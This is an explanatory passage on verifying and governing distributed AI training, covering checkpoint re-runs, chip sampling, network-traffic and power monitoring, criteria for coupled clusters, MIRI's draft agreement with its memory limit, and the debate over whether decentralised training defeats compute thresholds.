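An exact match has an error of 0. Suppose the developer claims that site A trained alone, and an inspector re-runs the 100 steps before an exchange on A's data. The checkpoint saved just after the exchange also includes site B's training. If the sites take a plain average of their pseudo-gradients, and these are equally long and at right angles, as DiLoCo's nearly are, the re-run ends 0.71 pseudo-gradient lengths away from the saved checkpoint. The error is 0.71 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.83, far more than small numerical differences should cause over 100 steps.

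The developer could still claim that site A had also processed B's share of the text. A re-run would then match, because it shows which calculations produced the model but not which accelerators performed them. The inspector can, however, check whether the declared hardware could have done that much work. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing two estimates of the computation. In the running example, the numbers of parameters and tokens give 1.2 × 10^24 operations, but 600 H100-equivalents running for 29 days at 40 per cent of their peak can perform only about 0.6 × 10^24. Other hardware must have done the remaining half, unless the developer has also lied about how long the run took or how well it used the hardware.

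### How many chips to inspect

An inspector needs to find only one incriminating snapshot from a run, so checking a sample of chips can be enough. Shavit calculates how many chips owners would have to present to give inspectors a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end, if each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. An owner of 1,000 H100s would have to present seven chips a year, and an owner of 100,000 would have to present 771.

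If a training run spans sites with different owners, each owner may contribute only a small share of its chips, so a sample from one owner could easily miss the run. Shavit proposes treating all owners in the world as one when sampling. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimates that this would take 232,000 inspections a year and about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

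How much work each check takes also matters, because a growing number of models will pass the legal thresholds. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028.

Choi and colleagues developed a test that needs less computation, making it possible to check every segment. Language models temporarily memorise text they have just processed, so their loss on it drops further than their loss on comparable unseen text. If the developer invented a checkpoint or skipped much of the claimed data, this drop is missing or too small. They found the effect in GPT-2 and in Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters, and their checks added as little as 1.3 per cent to the original computation. They also have developers commit in advance to the random seed and data order, which makes it much harder to construct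 a false history afterwards. They tested their methods against known attacks but do not claim they are provably secure.

### What can defeat the checks

Shavit's system requires deep access to the developer's software, because the chip has to locate the model in memory and different programs store it in different places. Accelerators also run other work, such as climate simulations, and he knew of no simple way to tell such work apart from training. Until one exists, some chips would have to be exempt.

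With local-update training, an inspector re-running an exchange also needs every site's update and the time each one arrived. At 1.2 terabytes each, checkpoints from all 2,500 exchanges in the running example would take up 3 petabytes per site. A developer could save fewer checkpoints, but each re-run would then take longer. In reinforcement learning, the developer can't commit to the training data in advance because the model generates it during the run.

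Developers will also be reluctant to hand over their data and models, which Choi and colleagues assume the inspector can see. Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a small group of accelerators that both parties have checked, with no outside connection. The developer gives the inspector only hashes of the transcript, loads the real files into the cluster and lets the inspector see whether the check succeeded. With 60 H100-equivalents, such a cluster could repeat one site's 100 steps in just under three hours.

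The re-runs cannot detect contributions below a certain size, because two runs with the same data gradually diverge even on identical hardware. Accelerators do not always round and add numbers in the same order. An inspector therefore has to tolerate some error to avoid false accusations, but a loose tolerance could let a hidden site's contribution through if its share of the average is small enough. A contribution that small also adds little to the model, so this weakness matters less for large sites.

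Undeclared machines are the most serious gap. If a hidden site sends updates to a declared one, an inspector might notice that the transcript contains work the declared hardware could not have done. But if the declared site sends its model to a hidden one that continues the training alone, the declared site's records remain accurate and complete. To address this gap, Shavit proposes a register that tracks each chip from the factory to its owner. However, he noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to locate them.

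*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats the search for undeclared computing separately from checking declared runs. It recommends several independent sources of evidence, including whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that operators will be able to get around checks built into or attached to chips until researchers make substantial progress, for instance on detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) likewise finds that many of the ideal technical tools are not yet feasible, but Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections of data centres can often take their place.

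## Can observed traffic patterns reveal joint training?

Training transcripts and checkpoint hashes depend on records that the developer keeps, but other parties can collect evidence from traffic between sites, even when the content is encrypted. Engineers already use traffic patterns inside data centres to work out which accelerators share a training job. When distant sites train with local updates, the patterns should be fainter and easier to confuse with ordinary copying.

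### What an observer can measure without reading content

Network switches can copy passing traffic to a monitoring server, which condenses it into flow records. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, list what a record typically contains: the start time, the source and destination addresses, the switches along the way, the size and the duration. From many such records, an observer can work out:

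- how much data two endpoints exchange
- whether the data flow mostly one way or equally in both directions
- when each transfer takes place, and whether transfers recur at a regular interval
- which endpoints exchange data and which never do

An observer with a power meter can also check whether power draw changes during transfers. Accelerators use less power while they wait for an exchange, so a transfer is more likely to belong to a training run if power dips at both sites during it than if power stays the same.

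### Synchronous training in production clusters

Synchronous training repeats the same exchange at every step, so its traffic is very regular. *TopoOpt* (2022) examined hundreds of training jobs at Meta, most of which lasted more than 10 hours. Traffic varied within a step, but the amount each server sent to each of the others stayed the same from step to step until the job ended. According to @Scale's *Alibaba HPN*, a training server produces a few periodic bursts of, for example, 400 Gbit/s, while general cloud computing produces millions of small flows, often below 10 Gbit/s.

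*SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that Alibaba Cloud uses on a platform with more than 40,000 GPUs. Alibaba cannot see how its customers' models are built, but it infers which machines work together from bursts of traffic that recur in every training round, typically about every 30 seconds. The tool is meant to find network faults, so its published accuracy of over 98 per cent is for finding faults, not for grouping machines.

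Whether an observer notices the bursts depends on how often the equipment takes readings. *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic* (Luangsomboon, Fazel and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements over 5-millisecond intervals in a laboratory network training a small image classifier, with peaks more than 60 times the average. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster for language models, had readings only every 60 seconds, which smoothed out such bursts. The cluster's switch counters also combined the traffic of all jobs, so the researchers could not attribute the totals to any one job. In the running example, a one-minute average would cover six steps and hide their rhythm.

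Jiang and colleagues come closest to identifying which accelerators are training together, though only within a single cluster. Their system, LLMPrism, starts with each GPU in its own group. Whenever a flow record shows two GPUs exchanging data, it merges their groups. Traffic inside a server never reaches the switches, so the system then merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers. From one minute of records, it found 19 training jobs among 2,880 GPUs, and the engineers confirmed the result with the people who ran the jobs.

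That method assumes that GPUs exchange data only if they belong to the same job, which is true in a network used only for training. The assumption fails between sites, where copying a model's weights once an hour would be enough to make the method merge two unrelated groups. The one-minute window would also be too short to reliably detect training that uses local updates. If two sites exchange data for 10 seconds every 1,000 seconds, a window that starts at a random moment has only a 7 per cent chance of including any of the exchange.

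### Patterns to expect from local updates

None of these measurements covers a run with local updates between sites. The patterns in the table are therefore inferences from the algorithms for the two sites, assuming a 100-billion-parameter model, 10-second steps and 4-bit updates.

| Method | Each site should send | How often | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, 16 bits | 200 GB | Every 10 seconds | Both sites wait at every step, unless transfers overlap with computing |
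| Periodic DiLoCo, H = 100 | 50 GB | Every 17 minutes | Both sites pause during the exchange |
| Streaming DiLoCo, H = 100, 20 fragments | 2.5 GB | Every 50 seconds | No regular pause |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, H = 24, 24 fragments | 2.1 GB | About every 10 seconds | No pause, and each site keeps its own pace |

Periodic DiLoCo should be the easiest of the three local-update methods to recognise. Both sites send the same amount of data at the same time, every 17 minutes. Even equipment that takes one reading a minute could detect an interval this long, although it would miss the much faster rhythm of synchronous training. Covenant-72B's rounds fit the periodic DiLoCo pattern.

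With Streaming DiLoCo, the regularity of the traffic depends on the link's bandwidth. At 2 Gbit/s, an observer would see 10-second transfers with 40-second gaps. At 0.4 Gbit/s, the traffic would be steady, with no interval to measure. It would still stand out because it would last the whole run and be equal in both directions.

Decoupled DiLoCo should produce an almost constant 1.7 Gbit/s of traffic, with small irregularities while the syncer gathers its quorum. The data would pass between ordinary processors, so an observer who monitored only the accelerators' connections would miss the link between the sites. If a learner failed and came back, it would receive a copy of the current model, which would appear as a one-way transfer of at least 200 GB, much like a backup being restored.

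Traffic patterns depend on how data is routed as well as on the training method. When many participants exchange SparseLoCo updates through cloud storage, each site's traffic is mostly inbound, and the site appears to communicate only with the storage company. In reinforcement learning, the training site's traffic is mostly outbound, because the parameters it sends take up hundreds of gigabytes, while a million tokens of returning text take up only a few megabytes. From outside, this looks like a developer sending new versions of a model to a site that serves customers.

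Power readings could help distinguish some of these cases. In synchronous training, every step waits for the slowest accelerator, so an overheating server at one site should lengthen the cycle of power use at both. Under periodic DiLoCo, the two cycles could drift out of sync between exchanges, but the faster site would have to wait for the slower one every 100 steps. Under Decoupled DiLoCo, neither site waits for the other, so a slowdown at one need not affect the other. An observer with meters at both sites could look for these shared delays, though the published power studies each covered only one machine or facility.

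### Studies that classify AI workloads

Several groups have tried to recognise training from physical measurements. Much of this work is about what a given accelerator or building is doing, not whether two of them are working together.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) discusses an early example, a dataset of more than 3,000 workloads from a computing centre at MIT. Classifiers trained on these data could tell ten model architectures apart. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs report, such as power, temperature, memory use and the data entering and leaving the card. Their classifier also worked on most data-centre GPUs of a type absent from its training data.

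The GPU's own readings pass through software that the operator controls, so Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single GPU and sampled it 10 million times a second. They could recognise training mainly by the optimiser's update, which depends on memory speed and draws less power than the rest of the training step.

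*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a much coarser signal, the power draw of a whole facility. Its detector looks for the regular alternation of computing and communication, and tracks it as the run's speed drifts. A meter that takes two readings a second is fast enough.

| Study | Task | Result | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Group GPUs into training jobs | All 19 jobs found | One minute of flow records from 2,880 GPUs in one cluster |
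| *Governing Through the Cloud* | Tell ten model architectures apart | 95% accuracy | Over 3,000 workloads at one computing centre |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Training or not | 98.2% accuracy | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, with up to eight GPUs per machine |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Training, inference or non-AI work | 97% accuracy | 930 five-second traces from one H200, covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads |
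| Kimpson and colleagues | Training or inference | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | Simulated power draw, in five-minute samples |

None of these studies tested low-communication training between sites. The methods in the power studies would probably still detect training at each site, because the accelerators within a site keep exchanging gradients at every step. An inspector would then know that both sites were training, but not whether they were training the same model.

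Kimpson and colleagues' result also depends on step length. They searched for rhythms of between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, which correspond to steps of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. The running example's 10-second steps and Alibaba's 30-second rounds are longer than that. The detector could search for slower rhythms if it analysed longer stretches of data. But it detects regular schedules rather than training itself, and some inference also runs on a regular schedule, for example when a company processes a large batch of documents overnight.

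Operators can alter the patterns that all these methods depend on. The accuracy of Rahman and Tajdari's method fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest disguised workloads.

### False alarms among 10,000 links

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if joint training is rare. Suppose a regulator monitors 10,000 links between sites, ten of which carry joint training, using a detector that gives one verdict per link. The detector flags 99 per cent of the links that carry joint training (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99 per cent of the others (its specificity).

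false alarms = 9,990 × 1% ≈ 100

true alarms = 10 × 99% ≈ 10

About 110 links set off an alarm, and one in 11 of them carries traffic from joint training. At the 3.06 per cent false-positive rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured for single machines, there would be about 306 false alarms, and about one alarm in 32 would be real.

Repeated checks can produce many more false alarms. A detector that gave a separate verdict every five minutes would raise nearly 29,000 a day. Kimpson and colleagues instead combined a day's five-minute scores into a single verdict and got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. At that rate, the 9,990 ordinary links would produce about 15 false alarms a day. Combining scores helps only if the errors vary from one sample to the next. If a company's nightly backup resembles an exchange of updates, it will do so every night, and more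 data will only strengthen the false match.

Other information about the sites would help more. Suppose a register of chips shows that only 200 of the 10,000 links join two sites with many accelerators, and suppose the ten joint runs all use links in that group. The same detector would then flag the ten joint runs and raise about two false alarms. The register would rule out 9,800 links, and the traffic would only help inspectors decide which of the remaining 200 to check first.

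The 99 per cent specificity is an assumption, since none of these studies measured it for links between sites. The real figure would depend on what else the links carry, and AI companies move a lot of data for reasons other than joint training. Fierce Network's *AI 'elephant flows' challenge networks, Backblaze data shows* reports that one GPU loading data from storage takes in 8 to 10 Gbit/s, and that a customer with 30 to 50 GPUs can reach 100 or even 400 Gbit/s. These figures come from a storage company, but even much smaller loads would far exceed the joint run's 0.4 Gbit/s.

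### Three places to observe from

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) groups twelve ways of checking compliance partly by whether they require the suspected party's consent. Consent also affects who can observe traffic.

An internet provider can record the addresses, sizes and times of transfers on its own lines without the developer's help. But it cannot tell whether an address belongs to a building full of accelerators or to a film studio, and it has no power readings. It may also miss the companies that matter most, which can connect their sites with private fibre. Transformer quotes an analyst who says that Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to link its data centres. Monitoring would also greatly reduce privacy, since the provider would have to log who communicates with whom for thousands of customers to find a handful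 of training runs.

The data-centre operator can see much more. Cloud companies already collect data on their customers' hardware use and network traffic, and they know who rents large numbers of accelerators. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that billing data alone allow a rough classification, which providers could compare with what customers declare. However, an operator sees only its own end of a link to another company's site. Transformer suggests that governments could have cloud companies share information, which would let someone match the two ends. Many of the largest developers run their own data centres, in which case the operator is the party under suspicion.

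Commercial secrecy is a bigger concern here, because traffic records reveal more than who communicates with whom. On the platform that Jiang and colleagues studied, customers kept their settings private, but the records still showed how each job divided its model and data. The reconstructed timing of one job was within 0.3 per cent of its own logs. If a site in the running example sends 200 GB at every step, anyone who assumes 16 bits per number can work out that the model has 100 billion parameters. A cloud company that shared such records with competitors would reveal its customers' plans.

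Instruments installed by agreement could monitor every external link of a site while limiting the information reported outside it. A network card with attestation could sign the times, sizes and destinations of its messages, or only daily totals. The regulator would then not have to trust the operator's records, but it still could not tell a training update from a backup.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to settle that question. Devices on every link between a data centre and the outside, including links to the company's other sites, would hash all the traffic. The inspector would receive only the hashes, and the developer would keep the data. The inspector could later pick some hashes and have the developer load the matching data into a secure facility, much like the trusted cluster in Shavit's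 proposal. If the developer had misreported 0.1 per cent of the records, a random sample of 3,200 would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing this.

In the running example, such a check could establish whether a 50 GB transfer contained a backup or a pseudo-gradient. Each site would have to store about 250 terabytes of sent and received updates for the 29-day run, compared with 100 petabytes for synchronous training. The design also requires physical monitoring of the building to ensure that no link bypasses the devices. It exists only as a specification, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Taps inside a cluster could in principle reveal more, but Baker and colleagues list analyzing such data as an unsolved research problem.

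Agreed instruments therefore provide the best evidence with the least disclosure, but only at sites whose operators have accepted them. Internet providers can monitor other sites, but this yields much weaker evidence and intrudes more on people who have nothing to do with AI.

### Evidence or definition

Joint training can't be defined by a traffic pattern, because no pattern covers every case of joint training and excludes everything else. Sites that merge their models only once, at the end of training, may need to transfer just one large file. Two sites that back up each other's work at fixed hours exchange equal amounts of data at regular intervals without training together. Any list of patterns would also need revision whenever developers adopted a new schedule. Traffic can still serve as evidence that one site's updates reach the other's model.

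The evidence is strongest when there is hardly any traffic. Even with SparseLoCo's heavy compression, one update of the 100-billion-parameter model takes about 3.4 GB. If instruments on every link show that two sites exchanged less than 1 GB in a month, they almost certainly did not train that model together by any of the methods described so far. If the sites exchanged more than that, the inspector has to find out what the data were.

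## Which combination of criteria works for which purpose?

Rules need a coupling criterion for three purposes: to register hardware, to let an operator vouch for a defined group of machines, and to add up the computation that went into a model. These purposes differ in when someone has to apply the criterion and which mistakes do the most harm, so a criterion that fails for one can be good enough for another.

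### Three purposes and their errors

A government uses a hardware register to see who could train a large model. Officials compile it before training starts, when there are no exchanges, shared parameters or traffic to examine, so they rely on physical facts such as location, links and the number of accelerators. The worse error is to leave out a large system, as the executive order's definition did with the company with 60,000 H100-equivalents in each of two cities. If officials list two unrelated companies as one system, the result is some paperwork and a correction. That error becomes serious only if registration brings heavier duties, such as inspections or a cap the two companies would have to share.

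Attestation starts from a group that the operator has chosen. Omitting a member is the most damaging error, because an undeclared site can make the operator's statement false even when every signature is genuine. If the criterion wrongly includes a neighbour's servers, the operator can't sign for them and may be unable to attest anything.

Attestation requires, above all, a closed boundary and a record of everything that crosses it. RAND's proposed fixed sets would build part of such a boundary into the chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* claims that the sets would directly block the communication DiLoCo depends on, but the operator would still have to block or record the slower connections they leave open.

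For attribution, an error matters in proportion to the amount of computing wrongly left out or included. Leaving out a site that performed 1 per cent of the operations lowers the total by 1 per cent, which changes the legal result only for a model very close to a threshold. Leaving out half of the sites could halve the total. Overcounting is just as wrong, because it could bring a small developer under rules meant for the largest models. Link speed doesn't help with attribution, because the total depends on who did the computing.

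### Four cases

The cases below show where the criteria disagree.

- Two campuses, 1,000 km apart, have 60,000 H100-equivalents each and train one model synchronously over dedicated fibre.
- Three sites have 600 H100-equivalents each and train one model with DiLoCo over 10 Gbit/s internet connections. They exchange 4-bit updates every 100 steps, or 17 minutes.
- Two unrelated tenants have 600 H100-equivalents each in one building, on a shared 400 Gbit/s network.
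- A site with 600 H100-equivalents trains a model by reinforcement learning. A fleet with four times as much computing power, on another continent, generates the samples.

| Criterion | Two campuses | Three DiLoCo sites | Two tenants | Sample fleet and training site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same building, or a round trip under 1 ms | Separate (wrong) | Separate (wrong) | Joined (wrong) | Separate |
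| A link over 100 or 300 Gbit/s | Joined | Separate (wrong) | Joined (wrong) | Separate |
| Model updates exchanged at least hourly | Joined | Joined | Separate | Separate |
| Shared model state | Joined | Joined | Separate | Joined, if samples made with the run's own parameters count |
| Traffic pattern | Strong sign of a joint run | Weak sign, similar to copying | No sign of a joint run | Looks like a model going into service |
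| More than 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB at a site | Both covered, without grouping | All covered, without grouping | Both covered, without grouping | Both covered, without grouping |

*The second row assumes that the campuses have individual links of 400 Gbit/s. The last column has no verdicts marked wrong because the right answer depends on the purpose.*

For the sample fleet, a hardware register mainly needs to list the accelerators at both places. An attestation needs careful wording, because the fleet's operator could truthfully state that its machines computed no gradients even if they supplied most of the computing power behind a model. The fleet should count for attribution, because otherwise the developer could leave out about four-fifths of the computing power used in this stage.

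The shared-state criterion gives the right answer in the first three cases, but only someone with good records can apply it, and only after the sites have begun to exchange updates. The hourly limit is also right in those cases, though it would fail to group the DiLoCo sites if they exchanged updates every 500 steps (83 minutes). The link threshold can be applied earliest, but it wrongly treats the DiLoCo sites as separate and the tenants as coupled.

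Combining the tests with "or" or "and" still produces these mistakes. If either a fast link or shared state is enough, the two tenants count as one system. If both are required, the DiLoCo sites count as three systems. Applying the criteria in turn works better, because a later test can overturn an earlier result.

### The draft agreement, clause by clause

Under the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), chips form a networked cluster if they satisfy any one of three clauses: they share a location, have more than 25 Gbit/s between servers, or perform workloads together. The clauses would change little in the four cases above, because every site is far above the limit of 16 H100-equivalents and would need monitoring on its own. They matter for groups of chips below that limit. Suppose each site in the four cases has only 12 H100-equivalents, so that one site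 is below the limit but any two together exceed it.

Under the co-location clause, the two tenants form a covered cluster of 24 H100-equivalents, and the other groups do not. This result is wrong about joint training in the first three cases. The clause makes more sense as a rule about buildings, since inspectors who monitor whole facilities need to know that a building holds 24 H100-equivalents, whoever rents them.

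The bandwidth clause is weakest for small groups, which are the ones that need it. At 4 million tokens per step, two sites with 12 H100-equivalents each need only 3.2 Gbit/s per site to train a dense model synchronously, because traffic falls with computing power. At 1 million tokens per step, they need about 13 Gbit/s. To reach the 25 Gbit/s threshold at 4 million tokens, each site would need about 94 H100-equivalents, and both would then be covered without the clause. The clause still covers small groups that use tensor parallelism or train very sparse models, and groups whose links are much faster than their training requires. It does not cover the small DiLoCo sites unless all their internet connections are added up. Even then, three 10 Gbit/s connections would meet the threshold and three 1 Gbit/s connections would not, although either set would be enough for the training.

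Under the functional clause, which covers accelerators that perform workloads together, the campuses, the DiLoCo sites and the sample fleet count as coupled, but the tenants do not. It is the only one of the three clauses that covers local-update training at any link speed. A rule meant only for training would need a narrower version, because this one also covers the chat service in two cities.

The functional clause's weakness is proof. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that the clause already prohibited secret training across many small sites, but that the owner of a site could simply deny that it belonged to anything larger. An inspector who finds 12 H100-equivalents in a warehouse has found nothing illegal until other evidence connects them to another site. Such evidence could include:

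- software settings that name other sites or a shared parameter server
- logs or stored files that contain another site's updates
- a checkpoint that the warehouse's own hardware could not have produced in the time available
- purchase and payment records that lead to the same buyer
- the testimony of someone who installed or maintained several of the sites

MIRI expects inspections might find such links even if the owner has tried to disguise the traffic. Inspectors would do best to visit all suspected sites at once. As *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* notes, asynchronous methods let a run continue after it loses some sites, and the remaining operators would have time to destroy evidence.

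### What the memory limit adds

The draft's limit of 1,280 GB on accelerator memory covers some small sites without any proof of a connection. When MIRI released the agreement on 18 November 2025, its definition referred only to computing capacity. MIRI announced on 9 April 2026 that it had added memory, after its simulations of distributed training had shown a gap. The simulations suggest that a well-funded developer could use sites that each stay below 16 H100-equivalents to exceed the computing thresholds in current laws and in the draft, though with growing losses in efficiency.

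The gap arose because chips differ in how much memory they have relative to their speed. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* gives the example of 50 A100s, an older NVIDIA chip, which together are slightly slower than 16 H100s but have 4,000 GB of memory, more than three times as much. Since a DiLoCo site must hold a whole replica of the model, the extra memory allows a larger model, whatever the speed of the network. The paper estimates that the memory limit reduces the largest model an unregistered site can train from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion, which would rule out the 100-billion-parameter model in the running example.

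A developer who wants to stay below the limit then has two options. One is to train a smaller model on more text. With 10^25 operations, a 91-billion-parameter model would process about 18 trillion tokens, ten times as many as the rule of 20 tokens per parameter recommends. This model would perform worse than a larger one trained with the same computation, but it could still be useful. Developers often overtrain small models because they are cheaper to run. The other option is to split each replica between sites with pipeline parallelism, which requires more sites and heavy compression of the activations.

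Either way, the paper estimates that the developer would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and that a run with 10^25 operations would cost about 50% more. MIRI's April announcement, which summarised the research before publication, had put the increase at nearly double for frontier-scale models. Both figures come from a simulator whose main settings rest on experiments with at most 16 replicas and 16 billion parameters. The paper extrapolates to as many as 250 times more replicas, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

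The memory limit applies to accelerator memory, but developers can move some of a run's data to a server's ordinary memory, as Covenant-72B's participants did with their error-feedback remainders. This slows training without stopping it. A site that only generates samples for reinforcement learning needs no gradients or optimiser data, so 1,280 GB could hold a model with several hundred billion parameters. The limit therefore constrains the fourth case much less than the second.

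As worded, the limit could also cover rendering farms that use ordinary graphics cards. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* expects it to spare them because their cards don't use high-bandwidth memory, the fast and expensive kind found in AI chips. But the definition refers to "accelerator memory" of any kind, and a farm with 54 cards of 24 GB each has 1,296 GB.

The draft would cover some runs by size alone. Each participant in Covenant-72B had at least eight B200 GPUs. Going by the figures the paper lists for NVIDIA's closely related GB200 racks, eight such chips equal about 18 H100s and have 1,536 GB of memory. Every participant would have exceeded both limits, so inspectors would not have needed to show that any two of them were training together.

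### A layered design

A regulator could use four layers, starting with facts that are easy to check and asking for more intrusive evidence only where it could change the result.

**Physical links create a presumption.** Accelerators count as one system if the links installed between them can carry more than, say, 100 Gbit/s in total in one direction. The operator can rebut this. In the third case, the cloud provider could produce the tenants' separate contracts and the network settings that keep them apart. Contracts alone should not be enough, because two customers can cooperate, so the provider should also show that the two groups of machines exchanged little or no data. Kryś and colleagues include such cooperation in their classification of training runs, as several parties contributing accelerators at one location, but know of no example.

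The presumption puts the burden of proof on the party with the records, and it makes the threshold's errors less serious. For example, a provider with fast links between data centres on several continents would not have to register all its accelerators as one training system if it could show which customers used which machines.

**The operator declares which machines share a run.** A slow link creates no presumption, so the rule must require a declaration at any link speed. For each run above a set size, the developer would list the sites, the accelerators at each, the dates, the starting model, and any outside machines that supplied updates or samples. The three DiLoCo sites would appear as one run and the sample fleet as part of another. If separately trained models were later merged, the developer would have to amend the declaration.

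Honest developers can easily declare which accelerators are training together, since their software has to know where to send updates. If a developer is dishonest, the declaration gives inspectors a specific claim to disprove, so they don't have to work out the structure of an unknown system from its traffic.

**Inspectors can test the declaration with evidence of shared state or traffic.** Suppose one of the three DiLoCo sites claims to have trained the 100-billion-parameter model alone. Inspectors could compare the model's total operations with the number that site could have performed in the time, and two-thirds of the work would be unexplained. If the numbers match, inspectors can then check checkpoint hashes, re-run part of the training or examine records of transfers between the sites.

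When the evidence is unclear, who bears the burden of proof should depend on the purpose. A register can list the sites as possibly joined until the operator clarifies. An inspector should not accept an attestation if an unexplained connection crosses its boundary. But a regulator should have positive evidence that a site contributed to a model before adding the site's operations to the model's total, because legal duties follow from that total.

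Better hardware could strengthen this layer. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a guide to ways of verifying international agreements on AI, warns that indirect methods are hard to make robust against deliberate evasion, especially as distributed training advances. It describes chips that log and report their own activity, or a second computer attached to each chip to monitor it. Someone would still have to secure the second computer, but it could be easier to build than an advanced AI chip because its task is simpler.

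Bandwidth limits might also have a narrower use in verifying that chips are not training. A MIRI project from July 2026 studies limits on the links between chips for this purpose. Such limits are much easier to enforce inside a declared facility, where inspectors can examine the cables, than on the open internet. Low-communication methods weaken the limits even in a declared facility, unless the chips behind each slow link also have too little memory to train a replica of a large model.

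**Size and ownership records cover small sites.** Demanding declarations and logs from everyone who owns a few accelerators would be impractical, so below the limits on computing capacity and memory, the rule would rely on records of who owns the chips. An owner with 40 sites of 12 H100-equivalents each has 480 in total. That doesn't show whether the sites train together, but it is a good reason to ask. The same addition would have revealed the company with 60,000 in each of two cities, whatever the link between them.

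Ownership records fail if the owner hides behind other companies or uses chips that officials never registered. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* notes that developers can mix older, unregistered chips with newer ones in the same run. It therefore recommends combining ownership records with other measures, and rates each measure by how well it would work and how much it would burden everyone else.

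| Measure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Traffic monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
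| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

*Effectiveness and burden as rated in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?**

These ratings are one MIRI researcher's judgement, but the reasoning behind them is mostly sound. The measures also reinforce each other. A memory limit forces a developer to use more sites, more sites need more staff, and each member of staff is a potential whistleblower. Distributed training is also less efficient, so it needs more chips in total, which makes a chip register more useful. The measures are weakest against states, which can keep their own staff quiet and their own purchases unrecorded. No measure in the table gets a high rating against them.

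Location checks would help even where nobody can show a connection. In the paper's version, servers at known places time a chip's answers to encrypted challenges. Officials could then find many small groups of accelerators directly. However, according to the paper, many chips already in use could not support these checks and will remain useful for years.

### Does decentralised training defeat compute thresholds?

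The policy analyst Dean Ball made an early case that decentralised training might undermine compute thresholds. His *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in Hyperdimensional after the veto of California's Senate Bill 1047, considers rules that make data centres identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a large model. Ball argues that anyone who wants to avoid such a rule can see from it exactly how to do so, by splitting the run into three or four parts, or many more, and staying below the threshold at each facility. He also thinks the methods will improve, because large companies, start-ups, universities and Chinese developers short of chips all have reasons to work on them.

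Ball acknowledged that he did not know whether developers could train across facilities with different owners, over long distances or on different kinds of chips. Later runs have largely shown that they can, which supports his argument. Covenant-72B combined hardware from many owners, and Google's Decoupled DiLoCo trained a model across four US regions and, in a separate test, on two kinds of chip. It is still unclear how well such methods work at the scale of the largest models.

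Ball's argument is strongest against thresholds that apply to one facility or one provider's customer. It doesn't apply to laws that count operations per model, such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, because splitting a run doesn't change the total. A developer can still hide part of the work, which makes violations harder to detect, but the legal duty remains. Ball has other objections to compute thresholds, such as that developers learn to get the same capabilities from less computation, and these don't depend on whether training is split across sites.

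An article in Transformer addresses the general worry, without naming Ball, by focusing on who owns the data centres. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research compute governance, told the publication that fears of losing track were overstated. Only about a dozen companies own data centres that can supply the computing power for frontier models, even across several locations. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases and have cloud providers share what they know about large customers.

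This is a good answer for the largest runs, and it supports a duty based on ownership. Transformer's argument that hidden sites would need huge amounts of optical fibre, and that the construction would be easy to notice, is now less convincing. It applies to synchronous training at large sites, but Google's four-region run used links of only 2 to 5 Gbit/s. The article itself warns that reinforcement learning could reduce the need for large facilities and fibre.

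Concentrated ownership is more reassuring when the compute threshold is high. Only a few organisations can carry out a training run at the scale of Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 operations. But MIRI's draft agreement would ban training above 10^24 operations, and Covenant-72B reached almost half of that with participants who needed only eight GPUs each. A government concerned about models of that size can't monitor only a dozen companies.

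The replies from 2026 partly support both sides. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the assumption that frontier training happens in identifiable, centralised data centres "increasingly fragile", and warns that large runs could become physically hard to detect within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* agrees with Ball that developers could evade the rules as written, but concludes that its recommended measures, combined with ordinary intelligence work, could restore oversight. *The Closing Window* adds that intelligence agencies could search for hidden runs if a memory limit proved insufficient. It cites MIRI's work for that limit, so it is not independent evidence that the limit would work.

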